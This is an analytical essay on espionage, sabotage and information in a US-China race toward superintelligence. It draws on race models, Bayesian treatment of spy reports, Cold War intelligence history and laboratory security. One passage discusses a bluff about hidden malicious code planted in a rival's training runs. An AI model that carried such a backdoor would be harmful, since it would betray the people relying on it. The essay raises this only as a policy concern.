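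RAND researchers have since proposed strategies that depend less on timing an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, with most of the effort going into resilience. Spies would still be useful under either approach. Mazarr wants to know as much as possible about Chinese AI programmes, and expects this intelligence to become more important than reporting on rival armed forces. But a wrong report would do less damage if neither country had committed to attacking on the basis of such reports.

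### What a second source adds

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is running a dangerous secret project. It has a source who would report such a project 80% of the time if it were real. He would also report one 10% of the time if it were not, perhaps because he had misread a memo or believed an ambitious colleague. If he reports a project, the probability that it exists is

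(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

Of 1,000 hypothetical governments in this position, 50 face a real project, and sources alert 40 of them. The other 950 face nothing unusual, but 95 still get an alarming report. Only 40 of the 135 reports are true.

A second source who is equally good and learned of the project independently would confirm 32 of the 40 true reports and nine or ten of the 95 false ones. If both sources report the project, the probability that it exists is about 77%. If both got the story from the same informant, the second report adds no information, and the probability stays near 30%.

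| What the government hears | Probability that the project is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (its starting estimate) | 5% |
| One source, asked directly, reports no such project | 1% |
| One source reports the project | 30% |
| Two sources report it, with an even chance that they share an informant | 41% |
| Two independent sources report it | 77% |

The 41% is perhaps the most realistic figure for two reports, because intelligence services hide their informants' names even from allies, which makes it hard to tell whether both reports came from the same person. It is much closer to 30% than to 77% because two sources who share an informant would routinely make the same false report, which independent sources would seldom do by chance. Almost all the reports on Iraq's mobile weapons plants, for example, came from one informant, code-named Curveball.

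Even sources who have never met can be wrong for the same reason. If a laboratory's managers exaggerate the project to their own staff, an honest engineer and an honest accountant will both pass on the exaggeration.

For a government that fears false alarms, a source who makes fewer false reports is more useful than one who misses fewer real projects. Halving the source's false reports would raise the chance that a single alarm pointed to a real project to 46%, while catching every real project, with as many false reports as before, would raise it to only 34%. In practice nobody could measure either rate, because there is no record of past superintelligence projects to test the source against.

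### How sure a saboteur should be

Sabotaging an innocent project could start a war, and failing to stop a real one could mean domination by a rival. If a government thinks these mistakes are equally bad, it should act only when the probability that the project is real is above 50%. One report would not be enough, but two independent ones would be. If it thinks missing a real project is four times as bad as sabotaging an innocent one, the cut-off falls to 20%. A single report would then justify sabotage, even though 70% of such operations would hit a rival that had done nothing unusual.

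If a missed project is more than 19 times as bad, the cut-off falls below 5%, so the government should attack before any spy has reported. MAIM's first premise encourages ratios this high because it describes the alternatives as domination or catastrophe. A government that believes this premise would benefit most from a spy who looks for the project and credibly reports that it isn't there.

Requiring two independent reports cuts false alarms from 10% to 1%, but it raises the share of real projects that the government misses from 20% to 36%. MAIM's escalation ladder is meant to ease this choice by letting a state respond to one report with a private warning or a minor cyberattack and save anything drastic for better evidence. This is sensible as long as the rival sees a minor attack as a warning and not as the start of a larger one.

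*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which players advised a simulated US president. Each run began with an intelligence report that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most mental tasks, within 12 months. The players had to judge whether the technical claims behind that timetable were true. They all had the same intelligence but disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response. Even a perfect source on the Party's decision could not have settled either question.

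### Using a report can expose its source

To deter a rival's project, a government has to let the rival know it has found the project. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that it knows a secret training run will begin on 3 June. If only six people knew the date, Chinese counterintelligence has six suspects. It may even have given each of them a slightly different date to see which one leaked. If Washington says only that it knows about "a dangerous project", its source is much safer, but Beijing may think Washington is guessing. Wildeford and Delaney list threats mistaken for bluffs among the ways MAIM could fail.

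Britain lost a source like this in 1927, when the government read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union then switched to ciphers that British codebreakers could not read. The British had been more careful ten years earlier with the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. After decoding an intercepted copy, they obtained another in Mexico City so that Germany would look for the leak there when the Americans published the text.

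A government could do something similar with an AI project by attributing its knowledge to satellite pictures of a data centre's cooling equipment, or by waiting until several hundred people knew the secret. But the pictures would have to support the claim, and waiting would use up some of the months that MAIM's defenders rely on.

Sabotage can also expose a network intrusion. MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during pre-training, so they might well notice interference and could restore the last good copy. The attacker would then have delayed the project but lost its view of it, so it would struggle to tell how long the delay was. A state with one good way into a laboratory has to choose between watching and interfering, and it may put off interfering until it is too late.

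A state can more easily convince a rival that it is probably being watched than prove knowledge of a particular project. American laboratories have good reason to assume they are being watched, given their low security ratings. China has less reason to, because it destroyed the CIA's network and has reportedly restricted its leading researchers' travel. The United States would therefore have to reveal more evidence than China to make the same threat believable, and it probably has fewer sources to spare.

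### Pretending to be behind, or too far ahead to stop

A state that expects sabotage has a reason to look weaker than it is. Arnold thinks it would be rational for China to spread false information that understated its progress. It could publish only its older models, let a double agent report that the latest run had failed, or leave a false schedule where an intruder would find it. An American government could do the same. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy, which they call risky, in which the United States makes its AI development hard for a rival to understand so that the rival wouldn't know where or when to strike.

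MAIM also gives some states a reason to look stronger than they are. In Mazarr's view, a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack. A country close to superintelligence might therefore claim to have it already, and one far behind might make the same claim out of desperation. Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles served a similar purpose until the Americans counted the launchers.

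Delaney suggests another bluff. China could claim to have planted hidden malicious code in American training runs, whether or not it had. The United States might then hesitate to trust its own models with military work. Engineers would have to show that a very large system contained no trace of tampering to disprove the claim, which could take months and never fully convince anyone.

The two kinds of deception affect a spy's reports differently. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rival controls the source in the earlier example. If the rival wants to look weak, it will have him report that there is no project. An alarm from him would still mean a 30% chance of a project, because only a source the rival did not control would raise one, but a denial would lower the estimate to 2% instead of 1%. If the rival wants to look strong, it will have him report a project whether or not one exists,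 and an alarm would then mean only a 14% chance. Before deciding how far to trust a report, analysts should therefore ask whether the rival would rather look weak or strong, and the answer may change as its project advances.

Analysts can also check a story against evidence that is hard to fake. If a double agent reports that a training run has collapsed, the data centre's electricity use should fall, at least briefly. The rival could keep up the deception by leaving thousands of chips idle for a few weeks, but this would slow the project it was trying to protect. It would do better to fake a failure when the chips were due to stop anyway.

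Arnold warns that such disinformation would be destabilising, especially if the other side discovered it. If the rival's next run really failed, its enemies might mistake the news for another trick and attack a project that was no longer a threat.

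## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Even an accurate report on a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. A laboratory may drop safety tests if it learns that its rival is only two weeks behind, though it could run longer ones if it learned that the rival was a year behind. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this problem and reached different answers, mostly because they assumed different kinds of race.

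### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

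A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for itself, given what the others pick. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Kind of race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
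|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, enmity is high (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters little, enmity is moderate (µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is safest in both rows when teams don't know their own strength. Such a team can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race or only add danger to a race it was already winning. This described AI fairly well in 2013, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build. Today's frontier laboratories have some idea of their own strength, so spying moves them from the middle column towards the right-hand one, which makes the race more dangerous in the top row and safer in the bottom one.

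Information matters less when there are more teams. With five teams in the top row, the chance of disaster is 60% if nobody knows anything and about 67% in the other two cases.

### A comfortable lead or a close pursuer

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the gap between them, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team is indifferent when

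*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can therefore raise its safety level only to 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be better for that team than the 0.3 it would get from losing. Doubling the lead to 0.4 lets the leader raise its safety level to 0.8, and with a lead of 0.5 or more it can be completely safe.

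A team that knows only its own capability can't adjust its safety level to how far ahead or behind it is. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. Strong teams are therefore careful and weak teams reckless, regardless of how close their rivals are.

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a spy who secretly informs one side. Their assumptions give an answer for that case too, provided the other side suspects nothing:

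| What the teams know (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | Risk with capabilities of 1.9 and 1.7 | Risk with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows only its own | 5% | 40% |
| The leader secretly knows both | 0% | 0% |
| The laggard secretly knows both | 25% | 40% |
| Both openly know both | 80% | 0% |

In the close race, a leader with a secret source would see that its rival was close behind but still being careful, so it could take every precaution and win, while a laggard with one would cut safety just enough to overtake the leader. Open knowledge is much worse than either, because each side has to allow for the other's reaction. Over all possible pairs of capabilities, one secret spy leaves the average risk at 33%, the same as with no spying, while open knowledge raises it to 42%.

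A rival that suspected a spy would behave differently, which might leave the spy's employer worse off than having no spy. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which a defender does worse with a well-informed AI adviser than with none. In these games, the attacker knows about the adviser, and the adviser can't credibly promise to keep quiet.

### Private information as a cause of war

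*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) treats private information as one of two main reasons why rational states fight. War is costly, so both sides should prefer a deal that reflects who would win.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, a war would do 10 worth of damage to each, and the stronger state would win 80% of the time. The stronger state expects 70 from a war and the weaker expects 10, so any deal that gives the stronger between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting. But if the weaker state thinks the odds are even, it expects 40 from a war and will refuse every deal the stronger would accept. The stronger state can't correct this by announcing its strength, because a weak state would make the same announcement. A report from the weaker state's own spy is easier to believe, because the stronger state didn't choose to release it.

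Fearon explains why states fight, while Armstrong and colleagues explain why developers take risks, so both can be right. A government considering the sabotage that MAIM relies on might hold back after reading a report on how strong its rival is, but its own laboratory might respond to the same report by shortening its tests.

Fearon's other cause of war is that states can't always commit to a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is the greater danger in AI. A country about to build superintelligence can promise not to use it against its rivals, but nothing would hold it to the promise afterwards. A rival might therefore attack first even if both sides knew exactly how strong the other was. Better spying wouldn't remove that motive, and the rival might learn from it how little time it had left to attack.

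*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a situation in which only the leading state knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. A spy would learn nothing about this by counting the leading state's chips, but a source close to its leaders might find out if those leaders had already decided.

### When disclosure helps

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model but let luck play a part in who wins. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

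1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With *m* = 1, a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time. With *m* = 50, it wins 99% of the time.

Disclosure shifts from helping to harming as decisiveness rises, at about *m* = 6 in an example with strong enmity (0.9) and µ = 1.44. If luck decides most races, a state gains little by cutting corners even when its rival is close, so disclosure mainly helps by showing weak states that they are too far behind for corner-cutting to be worthwhile. If a tiny lead nearly guarantees victory, two states that learn they are close will sacrifice almost any precaution to get ahead.

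Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. Belief in the missile gap led the Americans to build quickly, which accurate public figures might have prevented. In the space race, accurate knowledge sped the Americans up. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed them that a close rival had just beaten them, and they launched a satellite of their own within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race. These examples fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and South Africa may have had no rival in a position to race.

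Leaders who don't know that a rival is far behind can take dangerous risks to stay ahead, but learning that they have time to spare doesn't always make them more careful. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, despite Edward Teller's worry that a test might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb". But the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

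Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the technology nears completion, so disclosing progress should make the race safer early on and more dangerous later. They also warned against hype about imminent human-level AI, saying that experts thought it was decades away, a judgement that looks much less plausible now. If AI has reached the late stage, their model suggests that rivals' knowledge of each other's progress could make the race more dangerous, though nobody has measured how reliably a small lead in AI turns into victory.

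### Models in which rivals can slow down

In the older models, each team chooses its safety level once. In newer models, rivals can watch each other and respond, so information can also support cooperation.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race between two firms that can each stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a firm left alone at the front would choose to stop. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would lose ground for a long time before its rival followed.

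Faster news can also do harm when trust is poor. A firm that doubts its rival will ever stop may wait for proof before stopping itself. Quick detection makes waiting less risky, so both firms wait and neither stops. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Delays are measured in periods, where one period is the average time before a continuing race ends in disaster. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, willing firms can still agree to stop together. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race. If it takes less than 0.6 periods, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

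In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that firms can slow down and speed up again, and that each firm sees its rival's models only when they are deployed. If the safe pace were half of full speed and models stayed hidden for six months, a firm that ran at full speed would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival noticed.

At moderate risk, firms can keep to the safe pace only if this delay is short enough. They race at very low risk and can hold back at high risk, regardless of how much they see of each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms reveal internal progress early, for instance through outside evaluators. A spy could also shorten the delay, but would discourage cheating only if the cheater expected to be watched.

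Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model states that may consider losing control of superintelligence worse than losing the race. They assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing. In their model, nearly equal states are the most tempted to race, while a clear leader may pause even though its rival keeps going. Doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes pausing rational in more cases. By that logic, a spy who confirmed that a rival's method worked could start a race that doubt had been preventing.

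### Fuchs, Hall and the Soviet bomb

In all these models, a team can learn how strong its rival is without becoming any stronger itself. But the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material as well as reporting on its progress.

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis, was already giving secrets to Soviet intelligence when he joined the American atomic bomb project. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old Harvard graduate, approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. Each separately gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it starts a chain reaction. Having two sources reassured the Soviets that the design was not an American trick, and they copied it for their first bomb.

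Hall later said that he had set out only to let the Soviet Union know that the bomb existed, but he ended up handing over the design. According to KGB records, he argued in 1944 that the Soviet Union should also follow the progress of experiments and construction.

The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying. By his estimate, spying cut an American lead of six or seven years by at least a third. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a lower estimate, a saving of one or two years. The historian Michael Gordin doubts that the Soviets saved any time, because they checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that the data spared them a lot of uncertainty. A saving of one to three years seems most plausible, since checking a design is usually easier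 than inventing one. Some of that saving came from a general account of the project that the Americans published in August 1945, which Soviet engineers used as a guide.

The stolen design also weakened the effect of Western control over materials. The Western Allies had cornered the world's best uranium ore, which made a simpler uranium bomb slow and expensive for the Soviets to build. But the Soviets' poorer ore was good enough for making the plutonium that the stolen design used. A stolen training method that needed fewer chips could weaken American export controls in the same way.

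### Time for safety

Theft can reduce the time a leader has for caution. Suppose a laboratory is five months ahead and wants to stay one month ahead. It can spend four months on extra safety work, but if its rival steals a method that saves two months, only two remain. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with *e* = 1, cutting a known lead from 0.6 to 0.2 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%.

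The atomic case is weak evidence for this effect. The United States had built and used the bomb four years before the Soviet copy worked, so Fuchs's spying did not shorten any test of the first bomb.

Leaders of the AI industry worry about a narrow lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, that he worried about what would happen in a race if the United States and China were equally matched. In 2026 Anthropic urged America and its allies not to make it easier for China to catch up. The company has a commercial interest in that advice, though this doesn't make the advice wrong.

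Having a smaller lead matters less if safety measures do little to slow a laboratory. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If so, a laboratory could lose much of its lead and still adopt them. The estimate excludes a long pause to solve a problem that nobody yet understands, the case in which a lead of several months would be most useful.

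Spying may also increase enmity. The exposure of the atomic spy Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have made international control of nuclear weapons less likely. But governments usually assume that rivals spy on them, so catching one more spy may change little unless he held an unexpectedly sensitive post. If enmity rose from 0.5 to 1 while the leader was 0.2 ahead, the chance of disaster in the model would rise from 60% to 80%.

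### Whether equality restrains both sides

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between states that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. When hostility is moderate, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. Between bitter enemies, a wide gap can be more dangerous than a narrow one, because the laggard may see recklessness as its only chance of winning. In that case, theft that narrows the gap might make the laggard more patient.

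This argument is stronger if the losing side can also cause a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can, but an AI laboratory in second place still trains and runs powerful models. Patience would help less if that laboratory had copied the leader's capabilities without learning what the leader knew about what could go wrong. It would be better for everyone if the laboratory stole the leader's safety methods.

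Hall made a broader case for equality. In 1944 he feared that an American monopoly would leave the Soviet Union open to blackmail. In 1995 he suggested that without people like him the United States might have dropped an atomic bomb on China in 1949 or the early 1950s, though he admitted this was hypothetical. He thought the world became slightly less perilous once both sides could destroy each other.

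The Korean War is evidence against him. Closing the gap made Stalin bolder, even though it may also have made Washington more careful. He had earlier refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared that the Americans would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would keep them out, but they intervened anyway.

A leader could instead narrow the gap on purpose and get something in return. *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the rewards of being first are high, the deal can fail for some sizes of gap. Theft makes such a deal harder to reach, because a laggard that already has the leader's discoveries has less reason to promise anything for them.

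## Mutual spying as an informal form of transparency

A deal like that takes negotiation, but two rivals that spy on each other already share some information without one. This could steady a race, the argument goes, if each government had sources inside the other's leading laboratories and knew that the other had them too. Neither could prepare a surprise, because it would have to expect the other to find out. Both could relax as long as no alarming report arrived, without a treaty or inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* comes close to this claim when it lists espionage, alongside agreed verification, among what would make MAIM more stable.

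The claim that mutual spying restrains rivals assumes that each side has access to the other's laboratories and suspects that its own are being watched. If Beijing had an agent at OpenAI and Washington didn't suspect it, Beijing might be calmer, but Washington would have no extra reason to hold back.

| Arrangement | Who learns | What they learn | Who consents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided spying | One government | Whatever its sources can reach | Nobody |
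| Mutual spying | Both governments | Whatever their sources can reach | Nobody, though each expects it |
| Agreed inspection | Both governments | What the agreement lets inspectors see | Both, in writing |
| Satellite monitoring | Any state with satellites | Buildings, cooling equipment, construction | Nobody has to, though a treaty can protect it |

### Rainer Rupp inside NATO

The usual example of a spy who calmed the side he worked for is Rainer Rupp, a West German whom the Stasi, East Germany's security service, recruited when he was a left-wing student. He started work at NATO headquarters in Brussels in 1977, under the code name Topas, or Topaz. According to The Berliner's *Cooling the Cold War*, he photographed about 10,000 pages of classified documents over the next decade. He sent urgent messages to East Berlin from a phone booth, using a device that looked like a calculator and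 turned coded text into a short burst of static. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983, he reported that, as far as he could see, NATO was not planning an attack.

According to The Berliner, Soviet bombers were waiting with their engines running, and Moscow called off its offensive when Rupp's message arrived. Rupp says he has never claimed to have prevented a war. If Miles is right that Soviet leaders never considered a pre-emptive strike, there was no offensive to call off. Miles also attributes much of the Soviet bloc's confidence to electronic listening. Soviet officers monitored an hourly test signal on the network NATO would have used to release nuclear weapons and believed they would recognise a real order, so Rupp's report would have confirmed what they could already hear.

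NATO learned how much he had taken only after East Germany collapsed, and the German authorities arrested him in 1993. He can't have restrained Western leaders who didn't know he was there. The West also had an undetected source at the time, Oleg Gordievsky, in the KGB's London station. So in 1983 each alliance had an excellent source inside the other, but neither was much reassured. Moscow kept looking for signs of an attack, and many American analysts refused to believe that Moscow was afraid of one.

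### What the 1972 agreements protected

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both texts let each side check the other's compliance by "national technical means", a diplomatic phrase that mainly meant photographic satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with these means or deliberately hide things from them. The subject was so delicate that the United States did not publicly admit to using photographic satellites until 1978.

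These clauses are the best evidence that hostile powers can agree to let themselves be watched, but they protected satellites, not agents. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, spied for the CIA for years while these agreements were in force, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1986. Agents could also make satellites less useful. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA employee, sold the KGB a manual for the newest American spy satellite for $3,000.

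Satellites photograph only what a state leaves outdoors, which helps explain why both governments could accept them. The negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check, counting silos and submarines rather than the warheads on each missile. A similar agreement on AI could forbid states to disguise data centres or hide their power supply. This would make a secret project harder to hide, but nobody could tell from satellite images whether AI had taken over the research inside.

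*Superintelligence Strategy* cites the ABM Treaty for a different purpose, as a precedent for agreeing not to fortify data centres against sabotage.

### The Gavrilov channel

Spies have sometimes negotiated with each other. In 1983 the KGB proposed a secret channel to Carl Gebhardt, the CIA's station chief in Moscow, to avoid needless trouble between the two services, according to The Intercept's *The CIA Had a Rule Against Meeting the KGB Alone* (2018). The CIA agreed, and the two sides named the channel after Gavrilov, a 19th-century Russian poet. Senior officers met in European cities until the end of the Cold War. The CIA always sent at least two people, so that nobody could pass secrets to the KGB unobserved or be suspected of doing so.

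Less regular meetings had begun earlier. The Moscow Times' *For 20 Years, CIA-KGB Talked Via Back Channels* dates one to 1976, when the CIA wanted to know whether the KGB had been involved in the murder of its Athens station chief. At other meetings, the Soviets complained that the Americans were drugging and kidnapping their officers. By 1989 a secure telephone line connected the two headquarters.

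The officers in these accounts were settling disputes about how spies should behave. They did not reassure each other about war plans or agree to leave each other's agents alone. The channel is therefore evidence only that rival services can set limits on their methods. The CIA and the MSS could in principle agree never to alter a laboratory's training code, however much of it they read. Neither could easily verify that the other was complying, but the agreement would give a service that found an intruder some reason to ask questions before retaliating.

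A private channel can also be used to deceive. Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working in Washington as a press attaché, met Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, more than 40 times in 15 months, by Time's count. In 1962 he passed on false assurances that the Soviet Union was sending only defensive weapons to Cuba.

### Four premises of the argument

Stated in full, the argument for mutual spying needs four premises:

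1. Each side has sources in places where a dangerous project would be noticeable.
2. Each government believes its sources.
3. Each side puts up with the other's sources.
4. Each treats a lack of alarming reports as evidence that nothing is wrong.

An intelligence service can have good agents inside a rival's institutions but none with access to the decisions it needs to know about. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer write in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that the KGB and the Stasi had well-placed agents at NATO headquarters but apparently nobody who could report an American decision to launch a nuclear attack. They had to rely on signs they could observe from outside, including activity in the White House car park. Similarly, an agent at a frontier AI laboratory might hear nothing about a project the government ran elsewhere.

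Even a stolen plan may not reassure a government that distrusts whoever wrote it. The Stasi obtained the 1981 war plan of an American army corps in Germany and acknowledged in its preface to the document that NATO's concept was defensive. Soviet and East German leaders nevertheless treated the defensive plans as a cover for a first strike, according to Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans*. The KGB knew that NATO had designed its "crisis management" procedures to give warning of a Warsaw Pact attack, but declared that they would serve equally well for launching a NATO attack. A Chinese official who read an American laboratory's genuine safety plan could just as easily dismiss it as something the company had written for regulators.

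The Wilson Center concludes that this "unintended transparency" failed to reassure Soviet leaders about NATO's intentions but did make them respect its strength. They realized that they could not win a technological competition with the West. This is decent evidence that spying can help deterrence. It offers much less hope that spying will calm a race, since a laboratory that learns how strong its rival is may speed up.

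Governments do not tolerate spies they can identify. A defender of the argument can reply that they don't need to, as long as each government believes there are other spies it hasn't caught. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, has said he assumes that China gets nightly downloads of everything American AI laboratories produce. But an executive who shares that belief has a reason to tell fewer people about the next training run, and doing so makes the belief less true.

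Michael Herman, an intelligence scholar who had worked for decades at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, explained in *Intelligence as Threats and Reassurance* (2011) that what a government learns about its rival can calm it, but the way it collects the information can alarm the rival. American U-2 flights over the Soviet Union did both. From 1956 they helped show that the Soviet bomber force was much smaller than many Americans feared, but in May 1960 the Soviets shot one down, and the row wrecked a summit in Paris. Breaking into a laboratory's network is more like flying a U-2 over a country than watching it by satellite, and is worse in one respect, because the same access could let the intruder damage the training run.

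An absence of warning signs can also mean that nobody noticed them. Leonard Perroots, the American air intelligence chief who chose not to raise the alert level during Able Archer, later concluded that at least some Soviet air units facing Central Europe had secretly stopped their routine flying at the time, which can mean that a unit is preparing its aircraft for something else. Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* reports that the West missed the pause. Western commanders had been calm partly because they did not know about it.

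The KGB had the opposite experience. Its search for signs of a nuclear attack, Operation RYAN, was still producing monthly summaries in April 1989. Vadim Bakatin, the agency's last chairman, said these amounted to regular statements that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. According to Schaefer and colleagues, the KGB expanded the operation in 1984, setting aside 300 posts for it, and kept it running through years of disarmament talks, although under the fourth premise such reports should gradually have persuaded Moscow that it was safe.

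### Why reassurance and exposure come together

Even if the four premises held, a source who could prove that a laboratory was doing nothing dangerous would probably have to learn much that the laboratory had other reasons to hide. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe this trade-off in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). An arms agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but not so much that it helps one side attack or overtake the other. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states keep arming, even if both would prefer a limit. Their evidence comes from Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War.

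Iraq's fear of exposure had some basis. UN inspectors needed to visit guarded sites, including some connected with Saddam Hussein's personal security, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on the people who protected him. The United States has also hesitated to accept inspections. While negotiating a treaty on medium-range missiles in 1987, it demanded the right to inspect suspicious sites anywhere at short notice. When the Soviets showed they were willing, American officials had to consider letting Soviet inspectors into American weapons plants, and the United States reduced its demand.

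The trade-off looks particularly severe in AI because the code and experiment logs that would best show what a laboratory is doing are also the files a competitor would steal. A missile inspector, by contrast, can count launchers without learning how to build one.

Spying handles this problem poorly because the government being watched has no control over what the spy takes. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes AI inspectors instead, though it calls the idea speculative. A program would examine code and commands at the site and report only whether the laboratory was keeping to the agreed limits, perhaps as a single yes or no. Both governments would have to trust the program and the chips it ran on, and be confident that it was examining all the work. If engineers could solve those problems, each side could check that the other was keeping to the limits without learning how the other builds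 its AI.

### How secure laboratories should be

Anyone who thinks mutual spying is useful has to decide how secure laboratories should be against it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want laboratories to be secure against well-resourced terrorists and against insiders who might leak a model for ideological reasons. They think security against the most capable states is implausible, because it could take years of extreme effort and would mean dismissing many foreign researchers and moving everyone else to an isolated site. They also expect it to increase the risk of sabotage under MAIM. They worry more about the public release of a dangerous model than about a superpower stealing it, because nobody can reverse a release and terrorists could use the model. On RAND's scale of security levels, Hendrycks considers SL3 or SL4 a much higher priority than SL5.

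Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for nearly the reverse in 2024. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. He thought companies could do this only with the government's help. He accepted that this would slow research, but preferred an American lead that grew at 90% of its normal speed to one that China could steal. In his view, a lead of a year or two would leave time for safety work that a lead of a month or two would not.

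Aschenbrenner also rightly points out that Russia, Iran and North Korea, not only China, could exploit weak security. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a level of defence that stops terrorists but not superpowers, and that level will be hard to find if AI gives small groups the skills that only state hackers used to have. The policy also undermines itself a little, because a laboratory that reached even its target of SL4 could keep out ordinary operations by the leading state services, which would end most routine spying. A rival could still get in by making the laboratory a top priority, but discovering that kind of operation would be more alarming.

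Aschenbrenner says less about one risk of his proposal, which is that a rival that suddenly loses sight of a laboratory may assume the worst. A move to a guarded desert compound would look much like the start of a bid for dominance. A government could reduce this danger by keeping a laboratory's methods secret but not its progress. It could protect weights and training recipes as strictly as Aschenbrenner wants, while the laboratory disclosed the size of its training runs, its models' test scores and how long it tested them for safety. The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* contains a similar distinction, with reading staff messages on the lowest rung and stealing weights one rung higher, alongside covert sabotage. The rival would still need a way to verify the disclosures.

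### Leaky American laboratories and closed Chinese ones

Mutual spying can reassure both sides only if each can see what the other's laboratories are doing. American laboratories employ thousands of people who travel freely, change jobs often and sometimes talk to reporters. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of the researchers at most American AI companies. Hardly any of them will ever spy, but the MSS has many people it could approach, and it can put pressure on their relatives in China. The CIA has a harder task because China destroyed its last network of sources there, restricts leading researchers' travel and can execute a source.

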